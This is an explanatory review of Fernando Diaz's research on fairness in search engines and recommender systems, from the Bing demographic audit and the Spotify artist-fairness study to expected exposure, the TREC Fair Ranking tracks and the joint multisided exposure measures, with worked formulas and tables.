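# Fernando Diaz's research on fairness in search and recommendation

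## First studies of fairness to searchers and musicians, 2016–2018

Fernando Diaz is a computer scientist who studies search engines and recommender systems, particularly how to judge how well they work and for whom. He took his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and spent four years at Yahoo before joining Microsoft Research in New York in 2012, where he helped start early work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. According to his March 2026 curriculum vitae (Diaz, 2026), he moved to Spotify as director of research in March 2017, returned to Microsoft Research, this time in Montréal, in June 2018, and joined Google in September 2020. Since 2023 he has worked both at Google and as an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He has done nearly all of his research on fairness with collaborators.

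Search engines and recommenders are both information access systems, which select items for people and put them in order. On a job site, for example, a nurse types a query and gets a list of vacancies. A vacancy's relevance is how well it suits the nurse. Its exposure is the attention it can expect because of its place in the list, and this drops towards the bottom, where few people look. The nurse is a consumer of the system and the hospitals that post vacancies are its providers, and the site can be unfair to either group. It fails at consumer-side fairness if it finds good jobs for younger nurses and poor ones for older nurses. It fails at provider-side fairness if it always puts one of two equally suitable hospitals first and the other twentieth.

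### The audit of Bing

Diaz studied fairness to searchers first. While he was still at Microsoft, he and five co-authors examined whether the company's search engine, Bing, served people of different ages and genders equally well. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compares search engines to libraries, which ought to give everyone equal access to information. Checking whether Bing did so was hard because nobody can ask millions of people how each search went. Engineers instead infer satisfaction from behaviour, such as what people clicked, how long they stayed on the page, and whether they reworded the query and searched again.

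This causes trouble when groups differ in their habits. One standard measure counts a click as successful if the person stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. If engineers chose that threshold by watching younger people, and older people read more slowly, an older reader could spend more than 30 seconds finding out that a page is useless, and the click would still count as a success. Averages can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, people in their twenties account for 80% of searches and people over fifty for 10%, and the older group asks much more about retirement planning. Bing could answer those queries badly with little effect on the overall average.

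The data were two weeks of logs from February 2016 for a random sample of Bing users on desktops and laptops in the English-speaking US market. After cleaning, the team had 32 million results-page views by 4 million people. Ages and genders came from account registrations. The team also predicted both from each person's search history and dropped anyone whose prediction and registration disagreed. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed people whose searches were unusual for their age or gender, and they could easily be among the worst served. The age groups were very uneven. People aged 55 to 74 made up 45% of the sample, those aged 18 to 34 only 13%, and those under 18 less than 1%.

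The team compared four measures of behaviour: clicks on the results page, successful clicks, the rate at which people reformulated their queries, and "graded utility", a model's four-level estimate of satisfaction based on how the search ended and how much effort it took. In the raw data, older people did better on all four, while men and women scored alike. On a normalised scale, successful clicks were 0 for the youngest group and 0.31 for the oldest. But older people also searched for different things. About 30% of them issued navigational queries, which are meant to reach a particular website, compared with 13% of younger people. Younger people issued more of the rare queries that search engines tend to handle worse. These differences in queries could explain the entire gap between age groups.

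*Context matching* was the strictest of the three methods the team tried against this problem. Like matched comparisons in medicine and the social sciences, it compares only cases that are as nearly identical as possible, in this case searches. The team kept navigational queries with at least ten views from every demographic group. For each query, they found the result on which most searches had ended with a successful click and kept only the searches that ended there, as a sign that the people had wanted the same thing. They also required the first eight results to be the same. This left 1.2 million views, from 617,000 people and 19,000 distinct queries. In the matched data, the age gap was much smaller, and the results for men and women were still similar. The team reasoned that if Bing had been systematically underserving younger people, the original pattern should have shown up again.

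As the team acknowledge, the matched queries are mostly popular ones, which search engines handle well for everybody. The matching also selects partly on the outcome, because it drops failed searches, which have no final successful click. Those are the searches where poor service would be most likely to show. The matched comparison is therefore good evidence that the mix of queries explained much of the raw gap, but much weaker evidence that Bing served all ages equally well on hard queries.

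*A multilevel model* of query difficulty took in that wider range of queries, at the price of no longer controlling for what the person wanted. For each of the four measures the team fitted

expected value = f⁻¹(α + βX),

where X is the difficulty of the query, α sets the level of the measure and β sets how fast it changes as queries get harder. The function f adapts the formula to the kind of number involved, such as a count or a rate. Every combination of age group, gender and topic has its own α and β. Each of these is in turn a sum: an overall value, plus a contribution from age, one from gender, one from topic and one from the particular combination. The model treats the contributions as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, which stops it from reading too much into combinations with little data.

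The usual estimates of query difficulty rely on the same behaviour that age might distort, so the team sorted each group's queries by graded utility within that group and then averaged each query's percentile position across the groups. When they fitted the model to 1.4 million page views, they found almost no effect of gender. Older people scored slightly higher on all four measures, and for successful clicks the difference was larger on difficult queries.

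*Comparing pairs of searches* was the most direct approach. The team took two views of results for the same query, by people from different groups, and judged which person had been more satisfied, rather than estimating each group's satisfaction and subtracting. They compared 2.7 billion pairs from roughly 62,000 queries, using a fixed sequence of rules. The person who reformulated the query less counted as more satisfied. If there was no difference, the team chose the person with higher graded utility, provided the gap was larger than 0.4, and after that the person with more successful clicks, provided the gap was more than two. A last rule accepted smaller gaps if both measures agreed. Pairs that met none of these conditions got no label. The team set the thresholds by using the multilevel model to find the largest difference that demographic habits seemed able to produce, then multiplying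 it by 2.5.

A second model, fitted to the labelled pairs, estimated the probability that a person from one age group was more satisfied than a person from another. The older person was more likely to be the more satisfied one, especially when the ages were further apart, but every probability was close to 0.5, which would mean no difference. The labelling rules check reformulation first and set no threshold for it, so if older people retype queries less often out of habit, the procedure counts that as satisfaction.

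The team then repeated the pair comparison on an unnamed leading competitor, using data that anyone outside the company could get. The data came from comScore, an internet analytics firm with a panel of volunteers, and covered one week in November 2011. They included only clicks on the results page, so the team labeled a pair only if the two people differed by more than two clicks. The pattern was the same across 1.2 million pairs. Gender had little effect, and values were slightly higher for older people.

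Mehrotra and colleagues took this as evidence against a real age gap. Two companies had developed their search engines independently, so they thought it more likely that older and younger people behave differently than that both engines happened to favour older people. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since two engines that both learn from clicks could develop the same bias. Evidence on reading speed was also mixed. Laboratory experiments had found no substantial differences between older and younger readers, but other work had found some when relevant and irrelevant text were mixed, which is closer to what a searcher faces.

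The finding on gender is more reliable than the one on age because it held under every method. The team found that older people were slightly more satisfied, but slow reading would make them look more satisfied than they are. The true difference could be zero, or younger people could even be more satisfied. The team called for a new kind of measure that demographic habits do not distort and that does not require asking people directly.

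### Musicians and listeners at Spotify

By the time the audit appeared in April 2017, Diaz had moved to Spotify, where the providers are musicians. A streaming service needs to attract musicians as well as listeners, so it cannot easily ignore the musicians' interests. A recommender built only for relevance tends to choose artists people already know, which makes those artists better known and leaves the rest struggling for an audience. *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018), with Diaz as the last of five authors, examined how much a service could do about this before listeners minded.

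They needed a way to measure how fair a playlist was to artists. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, defines the measure, which divides all artists into groups of equal size by popularity. A playlist's score is found by counting its tracks from each group and adding up the square roots of those counts. A playlist with two tracks from one group and one from each of two others scores √2 + √1 + √1, or about 3.41. A playlist with all four tracks from one group scores √4, which is 2. The first track from a group adds 1 to the score, the second adds 0.41, and the third adds 0.32, so adding a track from a group not yet in the playlist raises the score most.

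This score measures spread and does not reward obscurity. Four tracks from the group of least-known artists score 2, the same as four by superstars. The score also increases with playlist length. Sixteen tracks from a single group score 4, more than the well-mixed playlist of four tracks, so the score is only useful for comparing playlists of similar length.

The team compared several policies for choosing a playlist based on its relevance and fairness scores. The simplest blends the two scores and picks the playlist with the highest value of (1 − β) × relevance + β × fairness, where β is the weight on fairness. Another gives the listener the fairest playlist with probability β and the most relevant one otherwise. Under the guaranteed-relevance policy, the system discards every playlist below a minimum relevance and picks the fairest of the rest.

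These policies apply the same rule to every listener, but some listeners want only one particular artist, while others are happy to hear someone new. So the team also estimated each person's tolerance for fair recommendations from the difference between their satisfaction with fair recommendations and with relevant ones. One adaptive policy gives the fairest playlist to people who respond well to it and the most relevant playlist to everyone else. A gentler version uses the blend of relevance and fairness but sets the weight on fairness separately for each person.

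The team estimated these results without experimenting on new listeners, using existing logs in which the system had chosen playlists at random with known probabilities. To evaluate a new policy, this method keeps only the logged choices that the policy would also have made, and gives more weight to the unlikely ones. A playlist that the system had a one in fifty chance of showing counts fifty times. The estimates are right on average but can be noisy, and they don't measure how listeners or artists would respond after months under the new policy.

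The data covered 400,000 listeners, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. Very few of the highly relevant playlists also scored high on fairness, so choosing playlists for relevance alone would not also make the system fair. Among the simple blends of relevance and fairness, relevance alone gave the highest satisfaction, and fairness alone gave 35% less. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, satisfaction did not drop significantly until the weight on fairness passed 20%. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore claim that a service can become substantially fairer to artists without a noticeable loss to listeners.

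Guaranteed relevance produced the most satisfied listeners and, at the same setting of β, the lowest average fairness. The policies are not quite comparable at equal values of β, because β sets the minimum relevance in this policy but the emphasis on fairness in the blend and the lottery. The adaptive policies did better than a single global balance, with relatively high fairness and higher overall satisfaction. This makes sense, because a uniform rule gives some recommendations meant to increase fairness to people who dislike them, while an adaptive one can move those recommendations to people who don't mind. An obscure artist then gains listeners mainly among the open-minded, which may be fine for the artist but leaves everyone else's habits unchanged.

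*Fairness in Ranking* cites these results as an example of fairness without the trade-off that people usually assume. That seems too strong, given the 35% loss when fairness has the most weight. Giving fairness up to a fifth of the weight causes little loss, but the loss becomes serious somewhere beyond that point.

### What popularity groups leave out

The artists may not have considered any of this fair. Grouping them by popularity is convenient because the service already has the numbers, but it is unclear what an artist in a less popular group is owed. *Fairness in Ranking* notes that popularity depends mainly on the listeners, and that its relation to an artist's own effort is not at all clear. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), a doctoral thesis, makes the opposite objection, that the Spotify score ignores how popular the artists already were. If one group of artists draws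 most of the listening, an even spread across groups gives that group much less than listeners' own choices would. The thesis proposes an alternative that takes existing popularity into account. The square-root formula cannot settle which objection is right.

The score is also calculated for each playlist separately, so a service could score very well while filling the slot for little-known artists with the same few names every time, which would be unfair to the rest. Something similar happened in an experiment in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, which used a different method that also adjusted each list separately. On a set of film ratings, pushing each list towards less popular films at first slightly reduced the share of those films that appeared in anyone's list.

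Musicians care about more than popularity. When Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed artists about streaming platforms for *What is fair?*, the artists also talked about gender balance, local music and how openly platforms explain their choices. A woman with a small audience, or a band from a neglected region, may be in the same popularity group as artists who face none of the same difficulties, and the Spotify score does not distinguish between them.

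Finally, the score is the same whether a track comes first or last in the playlist. Later Spotify research, such as *Mostra* (2022), studied how to order tracks within a set and tried to balance the goals of listeners, artists and the platform. For an artist near the end of a long playlist, the order may matter more than being included. Diaz and other colleagues started with position in 2020, when they developed a measure called expected exposure.

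## Expected exposure as a measure of fair ranking, 2019–2021

Two groups of researchers had already tied fairness to position in a ranking in 2018. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims imagine a job site with six applicants for a software post. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so a site that sorts by relevance puts all the men first. The applicant in position j gets exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), a formula taken from a common measure of ranking quality, which gives 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place and 0.36 in sixth. The men then average 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims report that the women get 30% less exposure than the men, but their formula gives 45%. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

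Singh and Joachims address this with stochastic ranking, in which the system draws a ranking at random from a chosen distribution for each search. They choose the probability of placing each applicant in each position to serve employers as well as possible under a given fairness rule, then convert these probabilities into a mix of ordinary rankings. One such rule gives both groups the same average exposure. On the job site, it lowers ranking quality for employers only slightly, from 3.819 to 3.803. But the rule ignores relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still produce the same rankings, and employers would find an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place. Making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance avoids this.

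In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) wanted individual items to receive attention in proportion to their relevance. They add up the attention and relevance each item collects over a long series of rankings and count the gap as unfairness. Before each new ranking, their method moves up the items with the largest shortfall in attention, as long as ranking quality stays above a set floor. They tried it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and assuming at first that the top listing gets all the attention. When the site repeated the same order, unfairness grew steadily. When the method could rotate listings without a quality floor, unfairness returned nearly to zero once per cycle, or every 1,728 rankings in Geneva.

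Because attention is totaled across different searches, a platform can make up for a shortfall in one search with extra attention in another. A jazz singer who gets too little attention from people looking for jazz might get the rest from people looking for lullabies.

### Equal exposure for equal relevance

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra, Biega and two colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by measuring exposure separately for each query. They proposed that items equally relevant to a query should get equal expected exposure, which is the average over the rankings the system may show for that query. No fixed ranking can satisfy this. If two vacancies suit a nurse equally well, one has to go above the other, and if the list never changes, the lower one gets less exposure every time. A site that tosses a coin for the order each time gives both the same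 exposure on average.

Turning the principle into a number takes a browsing model, an assumption about how likely people are to look at each position. The simpler of the two in the paper multiplies exposure by a factor γ (gamma) at each step down the list, giving 1, γ, γ² and so on. The other also lets people stop once they find something relevant, so an item loses exposure when good items come before it. Under the simpler model, an item's expected exposure is

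ε = sum over all rankings of (probability of the ranking) × γ^(number of items above it).

The target exposure, ε*, is what the item would get from an ideal system, which always puts the relevant items above the irrelevant ones and shuffles the order within each set. If there are m relevant items, they take equal turns in the top m positions, so the target for each is the average exposure of those positions:

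ε* = (1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1)) / m.

The irrelevant items share the remaining positions in the same way. A real collection has so many of them that each one's target exposure is close to zero.

The error is the squared difference between expected and target exposure, added up over all items. Multiplying out the square gives

Σ(ε − ε*)² = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*².

The first term, Σε², is the *disparity*, which is high when a few items get most of the exposure. The term 2Σεε* is the *relevance*, which is high when exposure goes to the items with high target exposure. The last term depends only on the query, so it is the same for every system.

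With γ = 0.5 and four items, two relevant and two irrelevant, the four positions have exposures of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The target exposure is 0.75 for each relevant item and 0.1875 for each irrelevant one, and the constant is 1.195.

| How the system ranks | Exposure of relevant items | Exposure of irrelevant items | Disparity | Relevance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, relevant items first | 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.125 | 1.328 | 2.391 | 0.133 |
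| Shuffles within each pair | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.1875, 0.1875 | 1.195 | 2.391 | 0 |
| Shuffles all four | 0.469, 0.469 | 0.469, 0.469 | 0.879 | 1.758 | 0.316 |
| Fixed, irrelevant items first | 0.25, 0.125 | 1, 0.5 | 1.328 | 1.125 | 1.398 |

Shuffling within each pair removes the error without losing relevance, since a searcher finds two relevant items at the top either way. Shuffling all four lowers disparity further but produces more than twice the error of the fixed ideal ranking, because irrelevant items now take exposure from relevant ones. Disparity alone is therefore a poor measure of fairness, since it is 1.328 for a fixed ranking whether the relevant items come first or last.

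The principle requires equal exposure for items with the same relevance grade, but not for items with slightly different grades. When judges use several grades, the ideal system still puts every higher-graded item above every lower-graded one. If each of the six job applicants had a separate grade, the target would be the fixed list with the men on top, and that list would have no error. If the judges marked all six as suitable, the target would be equal exposure for everyone. The target therefore depends on how finely judges grade, and in the case that worried Singh and Joachims, proportional exposure may be the better rule. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the standard target gives underrepresented authors too little exposure if their items tend to get lower grades, and they suggest choosing another target in that case.

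### Testing the measure and training for it

Few stochastic rankers were available to test, so the team made their own by randomising existing rankings. Their search data came from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives research teams the same queries and documents and compares the results. They used 440 runs from a 2004 evaluation, each containing one system's rankings for 249 queries. They also trained two film recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of 25 million ratings.

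They randomised these rankings in two ways. Score-based randomisation fills the ranking from the top, drawing each item from those left with a probability that rises with its relevance score. Random swapping ignores the scores and exchanges items in randomly chosen pairs of positions. Each method has a setting for the amount of randomness. With the most randomness, the system shuffles everything, which leaves almost no disparity and almost no relevance, and with the least, it reproduces the original ranking. Plotting relevance against disparity across these settings gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a method keeps more relevance for the same disparity.

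Score-based randomisation outperformed random swaps at every level of disparity, for both search and films. Diaz and colleagues had designed the two methods to differ, since a random swap is as likely to move the best item as the worst, so the result mainly confirms that their measure can detect a difference they already expected. They also randomised half the TREC runs with each method and found that a conventional measure could not separate the two halves. They had calculated that measure on the original fixed rankings, so it could not reflect the effects of randomisation. The comparison does show why evaluating a stochastic ranker requires more than one of its rankings.

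Training a ranker directly for low error is harder than measuring the error. The usual training methods depend on how a small change in an item's score affects the error, but such a change usually leaves the order unchanged. The team therefore added random noise to the scores before sorting, a form of score-based randomisation, and used a smooth approximation of each item's rank to calculate the training adjustments. They then trained the same small neural network in several ways on a dataset of ten thousand search queries. Networks trained to predict relevance and networks trained to predict which of two pages was more relevant both reached an area of 0.229. Training for expected exposure raised it to 0.238, a statistically reliable gain of 3.9%.

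The gain was larger in a test of equal exposure between groups. The area was 0.112 for the network that predicted relevance, 0.141 for the one trained for expected exposure, and 0.178 for one trained for equal group exposure. The groups were three bands of web pages sorted by PageRank, a score based on the links to a page, so the test shows that developers can train a network for a group target but provides no evidence about groups of people.

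*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) has since made this kind of training easier. Building on the 2020 idea, it lets a developer write almost any goal as a formula over the items' exposures and leave the rest to standard machine-learning software. This includes conventional goals, because the usefulness of a ranking is often the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by its exposure. In the paper's experiments, the method learned faster and produced better rankings than an earlier specialised algorithm, which became unstable in long training.

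### The TREC Fair Ranking tracks

While developing the measure, Diaz and several of the same colleagues also ran a public competition. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes its first edition. Teams received queries from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, each with a short list of papers, and had to reorder the papers to suit searchers and give groups of authors fair exposure. The evaluation used 635 queries in five sequences of 25,000 searches, with many repeats, so a system could change its ranking from one search to the next. A paper counted as relevant if anyone had clicked on it for that query.

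The organisers did not reveal the groups until the teams had submitted their rankings. One grouping separated authors in advanced economies from those in developing ones, using the affiliations on their papers. The other sorted authors into four bands by h-index, the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. The fairness measure resembled equity of attention, comparing each group's share of all exposure with its share of all relevance across the whole sequence.

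A system that shuffled the papers at random scored well on fairness but was the least useful to searchers. The systems also ranked differently on fairness depending on how authors were grouped. A system that treats authors from poorer countries well may still neglect authors with few citations, so a good score on one grouping is weak evidence about any other.

The organisers listed several faults in their design. Clicks may favour famous authors, which is the bias the track was meant to counteract. The lists came from the top six places in Semantic Scholar's results, so reordering could not help a group's papers if the search engine had already ranked them lower. Only 2,866 of the 5,620 papers had group labels, partly because of a software bug and partly because some papers lacked author affiliations.

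For 2020, the track's organisers switched to expected exposure. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams could now submit 100 rankings for each of 200 queries. The organisers added up the expected exposure of each group's authors to get the group's total, and calculated its target exposure the same way. The score was the square root of the sum of squared differences between the groups' expected and target exposure, so lower was better. They graded teams only on the split between advanced and developing economies. They also added a second task, in which systems searched the full collection instead of reordering a given list.

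Six teams submitted 28 runs. In the reordering task, scores ranged from 0.428 to 1.067, and one team, NLE, took the first five places by randomising rankings based on the papers' text. Its lead came more from low disparity than from high relevance. The top runs all varied their rankings for the same query, in line with the theory, but they also used outside resources such as public word data, so it is unclear from the results how much the randomness helped. In the full search task, the best of five runs scored 0.748.

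The track moved to Wikimedia in 2021. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, the task was to choose articles for editors to work on while giving different groups of articles fair exposure. Randomised methods remained competitive. The three best runs from the 2022 task for Wikipedia editors, used in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026), all generated their rankings partly at random.

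### Estimating fairness from a few labels

Group labels like those missing in 2019 are generally hard to obtain. Finding out where thousands of authors work takes a lot of paid labour, and information such as gender or ethnicity may be impossible to collect lawfully or ethically. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) asked how well group fairness could be measured after labelling only a small sample.

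Their method samples mostly from the top of rankings, where items have the most influence on exposure. It corrects for this by giving more weight to items that were less likely to be sampled, as the Spotify study did with its logs. The team compared this with a simpler method that drops all unlabelled items and closes the gaps, which moves labelled items from far down the list into higher positions than they actually held.

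They tested the methods on 800 simulated systems with 10% of the items labelled. The typical error in estimating a group's exposure was 0.034 with their method and 0.141 with the simpler one. Their method also put the systems closer to the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Sampling items evenly instead of favouring the top gave an error of 0.042 and a correlation of 0.71. Favouring the top made little difference for measures that only count how many of the top 30 items belong to each group, as expected when all 30 positions count equally. The method also did better than even sampling on the 2019 TREC data. On book recommendations for 5,000 readers, with labels for the authors' gender, it did better than dropping unlabelled items.

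Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning right on average. That is true for a group's exposure, but not for fairness measures that square the difference between estimate and target, because random sampling error makes the squared difference too large on average. The method also requires a label for every sampled item. It would save money on labeling papers whose authors' countries are easy to look up, but it would not have helped with the TREC papers that gave no affiliation. Kırnap and colleagues also had no target to compare the estimated exposure with, so it measures how visible a group is, but not whether that visibility is fair given the group's relevance.

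### Where the measure can mislead

Even with complete labels, the same total error can come from small deviations spread over many items or large ones concentrated on a few, as Diaz and colleagues point out. With eight relevant items and γ = 0.5, for example, each item has a target exposure of 0.249. If four items get 0.1 too much and four get 0.1 too little, the squared deviations add up to 0.08. If one gets 0.2 too much, another gets 0.2 too little and the other six get exactly the right amount, the sum is again 0.08, but one provider gets 80% less exposure than it was due. Group totals can hide even more. In the 2020 track, a system could have met the target for developing economies by giving most of that group's exposure to a few authors.

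The browsing model can also mispredict where people look. Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, used webcams to track people's eyes as they looked at shopping and academic search results, and found that an item that stands out visually can draw more attention than expected for its position. Sarvi, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search*, found the same effect in a simulated online shop. People looked longer at products that stood out by their image, price or discount tag, wherever they were in the list, and noticed both those products and their immediate neighbours sooner. If a red discount tag makes people look at the sixth product first, a calculation based on position will underestimate its exposure and overestimate that of others.

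Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, proposed avoiding rankings with outliers, since nobody knows how attention spreads in them. Whether an item is an outlier depends on the rest of the list. A paper with 5,000 citations stands out among papers with 20, but not in a list with several other famous ones. Their method, FELIX, starts from a table like Singh and Joachims's, which gives each item's probability of appearing in each position. Many mixes of rankings can produce the same table. FELIX keeps the rankings without outliers, pools the others, splits the pool into new rankings, and repeats this up to 20 times. Each item keeps the same chance of appearing in each position, so the calculated fairness and usefulness barely change.

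On the 2020 TREC data, with outliers defined by unusual citation counts, FELIX cut the probability of an outlier appearing in the top ten from 39% to 20%. The distribution of attention is therefore still unknown for a fifth of the lists people would see. Heuss and colleagues calculated fairness from position alone and did not observe readers using the new rankings, so their experiment does not show that attention became fairer.

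They add that a lottery is fair only on average, so it is most useful for queries that many people repeat. A paper that matches a query typed twice a year could go a very long time without appearing at the top. For popular queries, people may dislike results that keep changing, and Diaz and colleagues leave open how this affects satisfaction. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the searcher's identity, so that each person always gets the same list for a given query but different people get different lists.

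## Fairness to providers and audiences together, 2022

Most of this work had looked either at searchers or at providers. *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a book-length survey from 2022 that Diaz wrote with Ekstrand, Das and one other researcher, treats fairness to both groups as one problem. It starts from research on fair classifiers, such as programs that decide who gets a loan, and explains why that research does not carry over directly to ranking. A bank can approve two equally good applicants, but a job site cannot put two vacancies in first place. Relevance also depends on the user, since a vacancy that suits a nurse is useless to a welder. The site has to consider employers as well as job-seekers, and people's clicks affect what it later recommends.

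Anyone who calls such a system unfair therefore has to say to whom, in what way, from whose point of view and over what period. The answers can conflict. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people alike, while group fairness compares how it treats groups such as men and women, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. Ekstrand and colleagues also distinguish "bias", which is a fact about the system and means any systematic deviation from a target, from "fairness", which is a moral judgement about the system's effects. For example, a music service that deliberately promotes little-known artists adds a bias to be fairer.

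They discuss fairness alongside several other responsibilities. Accountability lets people hold a company responsible for unfair results, through discrimination law or the publicity that follows an outside audit. Transparency lets people inspect and contest a system's results. Privacy can hinder fairness, because a company that does not know its users' gender or race cannot easily check whether it serves them equally well.

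### Six measures of joint exposure

Expected exposure already covered groups of providers. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022), which Diaz wrote with Wu, Mitra and two others, added groups of consumers. They wanted to detect cases where a system's errors follow a social pattern, such as when a job site shows women the low-paid vacancies.

All six measures summarise a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each cell holds the difference between E, the exposure the system gives that item to that person, and E*, the target exposure. Lower scores are better.

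| Measure | Who sees the items | What they see | A problem it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-F | Each person | Each item | A nurse rarely sees one of the jobs that suit her |
| IG-F | Each person | Groups of items | A nurse sees mostly low-paid jobs |
| GI-F | Groups of people | Each item | One job reaches men but not women |
| GG-F | Groups of people | Groups of items | Women see mostly low-paid jobs |
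| AI-F | Everyone together | Each item | One job reaches hardly anybody |
| AG-F | Everyone together | Groups of items | Jobs at Black-owned firms reach hardly anybody |

The group-to-group measure contains the others. For a group of people U and a group of items D, it takes a weighted average of the cells where they meet, squares it, and then averages the squares over all pairs of groups:

GG-F = average over all pairs (U, D) of [Σ p(u|U) × p(d|D) × (E − E*)]²

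The sum runs over every person u in U and every item d in D. The weights p(u|U) and p(d|D) each add up to 1 within their group, and they can be equal or larger for frequent users and popular items. If each person and each item is in a group of one, there is nothing to average before squaring, and the formula gives II-F. If only the people are in groups of one, it gives IG-F, and if only the items are, it gives GI-F. If all the people are in a single group, it gives AI-F when each item is in a group of one and AG-F when the items are grouped.

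The order of averaging and squaring matters because positive and negative errors cancel in an average but not once they have been squared. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two men, two women and four jobs, two of them high-paid and two low-paid. Every job suits every candidate equally well, and the site shows one job at a time, so the ideal is to show each job to each candidate with probability 0.25. Suppose instead that each candidate sees only two of the jobs, each with probability 0.5. Two cells in every row are then 0.25 too high and two are 0.25 too low. The square is 0.0625 in every cell, so II-F is 0.0625 whichever jobs the candidates see. The other measures depend on the pattern:

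| What the candidates see | II-F | IG-F | GI-F | GG-F | AI-F | AG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job of each kind per person, with all four jobs reaching each gender | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High-paid jobs only for one man and one woman, low-paid only for the others | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One job of each kind for both men, the other two jobs for both women | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
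| The same high-paid job and the same low-paid job for everyone | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| High-paid jobs for men, low-paid jobs for women | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| High-paid jobs for everyone | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

When men see only high-paid jobs and women only low-paid ones, all four cells for men and high-paid jobs are 0.25 too high. The average error is 0.25, and its square is again 0.0625. When each person sees one job of each kind and each gender sees all four jobs, two of those cells are 0.25 too high and two are 0.25 too low, so the errors cancel.

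On the site that separates men from women, every job gets the right amount of exposure overall, so an employer would notice nothing wrong. AI-F and AG-F are both zero, even though only women see the low-paid jobs. Group measures can also miss differences within a group. GG-F, for example, is zero when one man sees only high-paid jobs and the other sees only low-paid ones. A system with no individual error has no error on any of the six measures, but real systems always have some individual error, and a developer needs several measures to find out whom it affects.

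Wu and colleagues tried the measures on MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users of 3,706 films. They grouped users by gender or age and films by genre. They then reordered each user's top 100 films from 15 existing recommenders, using seven amounts of randomness, which gave them 105 systems. The order of these systems on II-F usually had little in common with their order on the other measures. GG-F and AG-F gave very similar orders, especially when the user groups were men and women. This makes sense because an average over thousands of men or women is close to an average over everybody.

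The best recommender also depended on the measure. For five of the measures, Wu and colleagues plotted relevance against disparity, as in the 2020 work on expected exposure, and calculated the area under each curve. The recommender SLIM had the largest area for II-F (0.641) but the smallest for GI-F, GG-F, AI-F and AG-F. WRMF had the largest area for those four measures and the third largest for II-F (0.600).

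These areas need some caution because the paper's relevance formulas for the five group measures do not match the expansion of the squared error. They square a sum of products where the algebra gives a product of two sums. With one person and one item per group, they should reduce to the individual formula, but they do not. The six measures do not depend on these formulas, so the low correlations between them are unaffected.

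Wu and colleagues also trained a recommender to reduce individual and group error together by minimising II-F + α × GG-F, where α sets the weight on the group error. On two MovieLens datasets, raising α from 0 to 1 significantly reduced the group error. Individual error rose and ranking quality fell, but neither change was statistically significant. These results are for film recommendation, where showing men and women different genres does not threaten anyone's livelihood.

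For jobs, the target is harder to trust because it comes from records of what people found relevant. If women clicked mostly on low-paid jobs because a site showed them little else, the target repeats that pattern and GG-F can be close to zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using random exposure as the target for groups in some cases. Men and women should then see the same mix of jobs, but the target no longer reflects their qualifications. They also leave open whether the measures can capture unfairness to people in several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women.

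The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) examined the disparity parts of II-F and AI-F, which compare a system's exposure with random exposure. They found that even the fairest possible recommendations may not score zero. With two users, three items and one recommendation per user, at least one item always goes unseen. The lowest possible score is then 2/9 for the II-F part and 1/18 for the AI-F part, which pools all users. The best and worst scores change with the numbers of users, items and places in the list. Rampisela and colleagues found no general formula for them, so they call the problem unresolvable. Wu and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, which helps in comparing systems within one experiment, but scores from different datasets remain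 hard to compare.

The critical study does not cover the full measures, which include relevance. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), lists II-F and AI-F among the measures with a further limitation and connects it with relevant items that fall below the visible part of the list.

### Commonality and public service media

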